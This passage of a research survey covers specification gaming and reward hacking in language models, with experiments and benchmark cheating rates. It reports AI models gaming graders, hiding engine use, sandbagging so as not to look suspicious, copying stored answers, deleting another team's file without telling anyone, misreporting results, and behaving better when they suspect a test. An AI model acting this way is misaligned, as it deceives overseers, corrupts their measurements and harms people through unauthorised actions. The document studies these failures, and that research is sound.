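Højmark and colleagues also tested morally neutral choices, such as between two equally good ways to build a list in Python. They used two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tasks, along with the original versions. For each model, they measured how much more often it used a style when the grader was said to prefer it. Training the models to cheat raised this difference from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so the models had probably learned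 something more general about pleasing graders.

In one hand-picked example, a user asked for an odd number, but a note alongside the request revealed that the grader would reward an even one. The model explicitly decided to ignore the user's request and satisfy the grader.

The results for o3 come from a single training run, and safety training might have changed them. The tasks were mostly short, and training on the invented documents may have changed more than the model's beliefs about graders. Still, the experiment shows that a model that behaves honestly because it expects a grader to check may pass every test of honesty and behave differently when it expects no check.

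### A dispute over what counts as gaming

A model can also score well in an unintended way because its instructions were unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, argues this using a chess test that another researcher, Dean Valentine, designed. The instructions told OpenAI's model Astra that the test would measure "your ability to beat current best-in-class chess algorithms". Only a win would score. The model could use Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, though the instructions did not mention it.

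Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one. It did not disclose using the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a definition that required decisions to come from the model's own thinking but did not mention engines or forbid any tool. Astra read the definition at the start of each of five games, never used the engine and lost all five.

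A much smaller change also worked. When the instructions referred to the model's "own reasoning" instead of its "ability", Astra used the engine in one game out of ten. OpenAI trains Astra to use tools, so the model could reasonably have counted them as part of its ability. Hoang concludes that researchers should distinguish a model that fails to infer an unstated rule from one that knowingly breaks a rule.

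The samples are small. If Astra had still used the engine in 45% of games, it would have avoided it in all five games about one time in 20. But the difference from 20 games out of 20 is too large to be chance, and the later ten-game tests support the same conclusion.

Under most definitions of specification gaming, including Krakovna and colleagues', the original behaviour still counts. The score depended on winning, the researchers wanted to measure how well the model played, and the engine produced wins that revealed nothing about this. The definitions don't require the model to have understood what the researchers wanted. Hoang's objection applies to a further claim, that the model knew it was cheating. The score is useless either way to a developer who only wants to measure chess ability accurately. Whether the model knew matters more to someone trying to predict what it will do when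 its instructions are clear.

The experiment shows that unclear instructions caused much of the engine use. Russell and Norvig's advice would not have helped, because a win is already a state of the board. The researchers needed to say how the model should win, as Hoang did, or remove the engine. Whether outside help counts as cheating depends on the test, and Jain accepts that some tests can legitimately involve looking things up.

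If Hoang is right that Astra believed it was allowed to use an engine, it had no obvious reason to leave this out of its report in all 20 games, though nobody had asked it to list its tools. It is also unclear why the definition worked. Astra may have understood the task better, or it may have taken the definition as a sign that someone would check for engine use. The result counts against the simplest version of reward-seeking, because only wins scored, and a model that cared only about the stated score would have kept using the engine.

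Unclear wording can't explain every case either. METR's instruction not to cheat was clear but made no difference, although METR tested earlier models on a different task. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

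In a reply to Hoang's post, Brendan Long objected that a model that needs such exact instructions is dangerous even if it never knowingly breaks a rule. Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions, already knowing which behaviour to prevent, and some sensible versions still failed. For example, when the definition read "Your own knowledge", Astra used the engine in three games out of ten. Someone giving an agent real work has to choose the wording before seeing what the agent will do.

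## Do more capable systems game their measures more?

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues predicted that good specifications would matter more as reinforcement learning improved, because a better algorithm can find loopholes that a weaker one misses. Later experiments partly support this. More capable systems can find more loopholes, and rewarding language models for results during training usually makes them game their tests more. But some of the most capable models of late 2026 have the lowest rates of gaming in published tests.

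A low rate can have different causes, because a system has to find an exploit before it can use one:

rate of gaming = share of tasks where it finds an exploit × share of those where it uses it.

Suppose a weak model finds an exploit in 10% of tasks and always uses it, so its gaming rate is 10%. A stronger model finds exploits in 80% of tasks but uses only 5% of those it finds, so its rate is 4%. The stronger model looks safer, but if new training made it use every exploit it found, its rate would rise to 80%, while the weak model's could not go above 10%.

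The 2020 prediction is mainly about the ability to find exploits. Nothing kept the Lego arm from using an exploit it found, so how often simple agents like it gamed their rewards depended largely on that ability. A language model may find a loophole and not use it, so its tendency to use the loopholes it finds matters too.

### Two experiments from 2022

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt tested the prediction in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, using the nine flawed reward functions described earlier. They varied the agents' capability by changing neural network size, training length, how finely the agents could control their actions and how much noise their observations contained. The more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward than the weaker ones.

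Sometimes the true reward fell suddenly. In the motorway simulation with average speed as the proxy, agents with small networks let cars merge, while those above a certain size blocked the slip roads. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition. A designer who tested increasingly large networks could have seen good results until one failed. The true reward did not fall under every one of the nine reward functions, though.

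In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised a language model against these proxies.

They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To compare the two, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used d, the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, as a measure of how far optimisation had gone. The gains in true reward fitted these formulas:

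- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. A larger α makes the early gain greater, and a larger β makes the gain shrink sooner. With best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. For example, let α be 1 and β be 0.25.

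| Answers to choose from | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

The proxy score of the chosen answer keeps rising down the table. The highest-scoring of 6 answers is probably one of the better ones. Among 22,000, many are about as good as the model can write, so the winner is more likely to have a feature the reward model overrates. Ordinary random noise would usually slow the gain in actual quality without reversing it, so the fall in quality suggests that the overrated features also make answers worse.

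The formulas summarise measured curves and do not come from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where it gives an infinitely steep rise.

Optimising against larger reward models, or ones trained on more comparisons, lost less true reward. The language model's size mattered less than the 2020 prediction might suggest. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it wrote better answers to begin with. Its true reward peaked at about the same distance, and it did not exploit the proxy more. Two sizes are weak evidence, but the result does show that optimising a model harder is different from using a more capable one.

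### Training models to reason

The models in that experiment only wrote answers. Today's agents can also edit files, run programs and search the web, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning to reason at length before they act. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of this training in eight settings, three of which involve programming or a command line.

In one of the other five, the model records sales on the last day of the quarter and can reach its quota only by logging an invalid sale. In another, it sorts a user's emails, one of which recommends replacing the user's email assistant with a better one. Some models might ignore such a message because it looks unimportant, so the researchers also tried a version that recommends replacing the user's Slack assistant, a different program. If a model hid the first message in 30% of runs and the second in 10%,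 its gaming rate would be the difference, 20%.

All the leading models in the study gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the more lasting result comes from four open models, each tested before and after reinforcement learning.

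Gaming increased in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from reasoning written by two models trained with reinforcement learning. The next smallest was 56%, from DeepSeek V3 to R1.

On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings, which would turn a rate of 10% into about 40%, and by 43% in the others, which would turn 10% into about 14%. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that the rise was larger in coding because much of the training consisted of coding tasks. The models may have learned to cheat on those tasks, or successful honest work may have led to cheating elsewhere.

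Some of the increase probably reflects ability. Before reinforcement learning, some models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat. But ability can't explain all of it, because two of the settings are multiple-choice questions, where even a weak model can game the measure by picking the high-scoring answer. Averaged over the pairs, gaming rose in seven of the eight settings, so it must have risen in at least one of these two.

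Letting a model reason for longer had a smaller effect. All six models in this experiment gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Each model had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced gaming. In the sales setting, for example, the Claude models logged fewer invalid sales when they reasoned more, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro logged more.

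*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) made a similar comparison with tasks such as searching a long service log or building a prediction program in several steps. Every task could be solved honestly, and a program checked each agent's commands and files for six kinds of exploit. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly by imitating examples, used exploits in 0.6% of cases. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning alone, did so in 13.9%.

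Thaman gave each model 40 separate tasks and 35 chains of up to seven tasks. If each task in a chain counts once, the total is 180, and the two percentages correspond to 1 and 25 cases. The gap is too large to be chance, but Thaman notes that the two models differ throughout their later training, not only in whether it used reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to cheating. Anthropic also used it to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a cheating rate of 0% in Thaman's tests. Systems trained in other ways can game their measures too. Rogero cites a 2018 study of programs that learned from labelled X-rays to detect pneumonia. They partly learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more cases, and they did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

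### Why the benchmarks disagree

Rogero calls the evidence on capability and gaming mixed. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark from 2025, found that more capable models cheat more, except for Claude models. Cursor's audit found the same pattern, except for OpenAI's GPT models. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding tasks, found that more capable models cheat less.

These benchmarks give models different reasons to cheat. ImpossibleBench changes the tests for a programming task so that they contradict the instructions. No honest solution can pass, so every pass counts as cheating. In Thaman's tasks, an agent that can do the work honestly doesn't need a shortcut.

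This difference alone could reverse a ranking. Suppose a weak model can solve 40% of ordinary tasks honestly and a strong one can solve 90%. Both cheat only when they can't solve a task honestly. The weak model can find an exploit in 30% of tasks, and the strong one in 80%.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats when honest solutions exist | 0.6 × 30% = 18% | 0.1 × 80% = 8% |
| Cheats when none exists | 30% | 80% |

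The strong model cheats less than the weak one on the ordinary tasks and far more on the impossible ones, although both follow the same rule. This may partly explain SpecBench's result, if stronger agents could complete more of its tasks honestly.

Task difficulty also seems to matter in Thaman's results. Some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. In chains of five tasks, the average cheating rate was 8.1% for the realistic tasks and 2.3% for small, simple ones. Thaman suggests that developers' training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution remains manageable. If so, cheating rates on a fixed benchmark will fall as models improve, even if the models would still cheat on work that is hard for them.

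Similar models can have very different rates of specification gaming. Claude models had some of the lowest rates in the studies by Thaman and by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues. But according to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one difficult set of programming tasks.

Training differs between developers too. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published the rates at which five models tried to cheat in its cybersecurity tests. A Chinese news report on the results, *最新安全评估报告：GPT、Claude五款模型集体作弊，GPT-5.4比例最高* (茄子, 2026), gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It gives 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

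The three OpenAI models show no clear trend in cheating from one version to the next. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.5 in 54, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The institute concluded that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability. METR found a different result for GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any other public model on METR's software tasks.

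Finally, researchers disagree partly because they count different things as gaming. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent has to find certain entries in a service log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the files in its folder, found a file where the grader stored the answers, and copied them in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit even though the answers were correct, whereas a benchmark that checked only the answers would have recorded a success.

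Most studies rely on people or language models to spot cheating, and both miss cases. The UK institute, AISI, used a language model to review each run and describes its rates as lower-bound estimates. Such estimates can differ widely, as they have for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. One audit found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, and another found it in 3.4% of successful attempts. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) later audited 22 models on 23 challenges and found cheating in 37.1% of successes. The models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly. The three audits covered different sets of attempts, so the later figure does not prove that the earlier audits missed cases.

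Kouremetis also tested whether instructions reduced cheating. Models cheated in 33.0% of attempts with no warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden actions and threatened with automatic failure. The warnings could hardly have made the models worse at finding exploits, so cheating fell mainly because the models were less willing to use them. But four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the computers that ran the test.

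*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tries to avoid unreliable judges by planting exploits in real programming tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This makes it easier to compare how often different models use exploits, though an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

### The newest rates

In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI hazards. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for each of 20 models. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. The table takes the rates for the two GPT models and the two Gemini 4 models from the tracker's main page, and the other rates from a news article, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

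| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable public models, so these figures contradict any simple rule that stronger models cheat more. Rates have also fallen between versions from the same developer. Claude Opus 5.5 cheats less than a third as often as Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 4 models all cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, although Flash is a cheaper kind of model. GPT-6.2 Sol is cheaper than Astra and cheats about as rarely.

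The figures don't separate a model's ability to find exploits from its tendency to use them. A model as capable as Astra can probably find at least as many exploits as Gemini 3.8 Flash, so its low rate most likely means that it seldom uses them or that it could do more of the tasks without them.

The exact order of the top models is uncertain. Gray Swan's margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, which includes Fable 5.2's rate and comes close to Astra's. But the gap between these models and the bottom two is far too large to be due to sampling error.

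Gray Swan also uses a broad definition of cheating. According to Faisal, one agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The agent crossed a boundary to reach its goal, but deleting the file was not a trick for fooling a grader. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers.

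### When a model suspects a test

Gray Swan's rates describe behaviour in tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary work. Suppose a model finds an exploit in 80% of tasks and uses it 5% of the time when it suspects a test and 50% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in nine out of ten evaluations, researchers will measure a rate of

0.8 × [(0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 50%)] = 7.6%.

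If it suspects a test in only one out of ten real tasks, its rate there will be

0.8 × [(0.1 × 5%) + (0.9 × 50%)] = 36.4%.

The best evidence that this could matter for current models comes from a quick experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot, a task with an obvious shortcut, built to see whether a model will take it. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". With the same line, the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, going from 57% to 53%.

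The extra line mentions a test, but it may instead have caused the fall by suggesting that the researcher cares about how the agent behaves and not only about the score. In Hoang's chess experiment, a clearer statement of what the test measured had a similar effect. If Fable 5.2 was responding to that suggestion, it may be better than Fable 5.1 at working out what people want. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by adding a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test.

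The result also comes from a single task, and peralice chose the line because it seemed the most telling one from an earlier set of experiments. The post describes the work as "very tentative", and peralice dropped its original title, which called the model paranoid, after another researcher commented.

On a wider set of honeypots that peralice's group is developing, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, nearly all of them in two of the environments. Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, cheated in about 30%. The two models tie in Gray Swan's tests, so the choice of tasks makes a large difference to how models compare, even when they come from the same developer.

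At first, peralice thought that the few cases of cheating by Fable 5.2 were grader mistakes, because the model's accounts of its work sounded honest. A closer look at the code showed that the model had misreported some of the numbers it used, in ways that changed what the solution did. peralice then tried an ordinary programming task with known flaws in its scoring. Fable 5.2 did much of the work outside the timed part of the program and tuned its solution to the test data. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overstates its results and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5.

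Anthropic has looked inside its models for signs that they suspect they are being tested. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of safety audits, and a judge scored how strongly each one showed the model treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this belief seemed to affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

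These percentages show that the belief affected choices more often in the newest model, but not whether it made the model behave better or worse. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of that effect. Without an estimate, nobody can tell how far a low rate in a test would hold in ordinary use.
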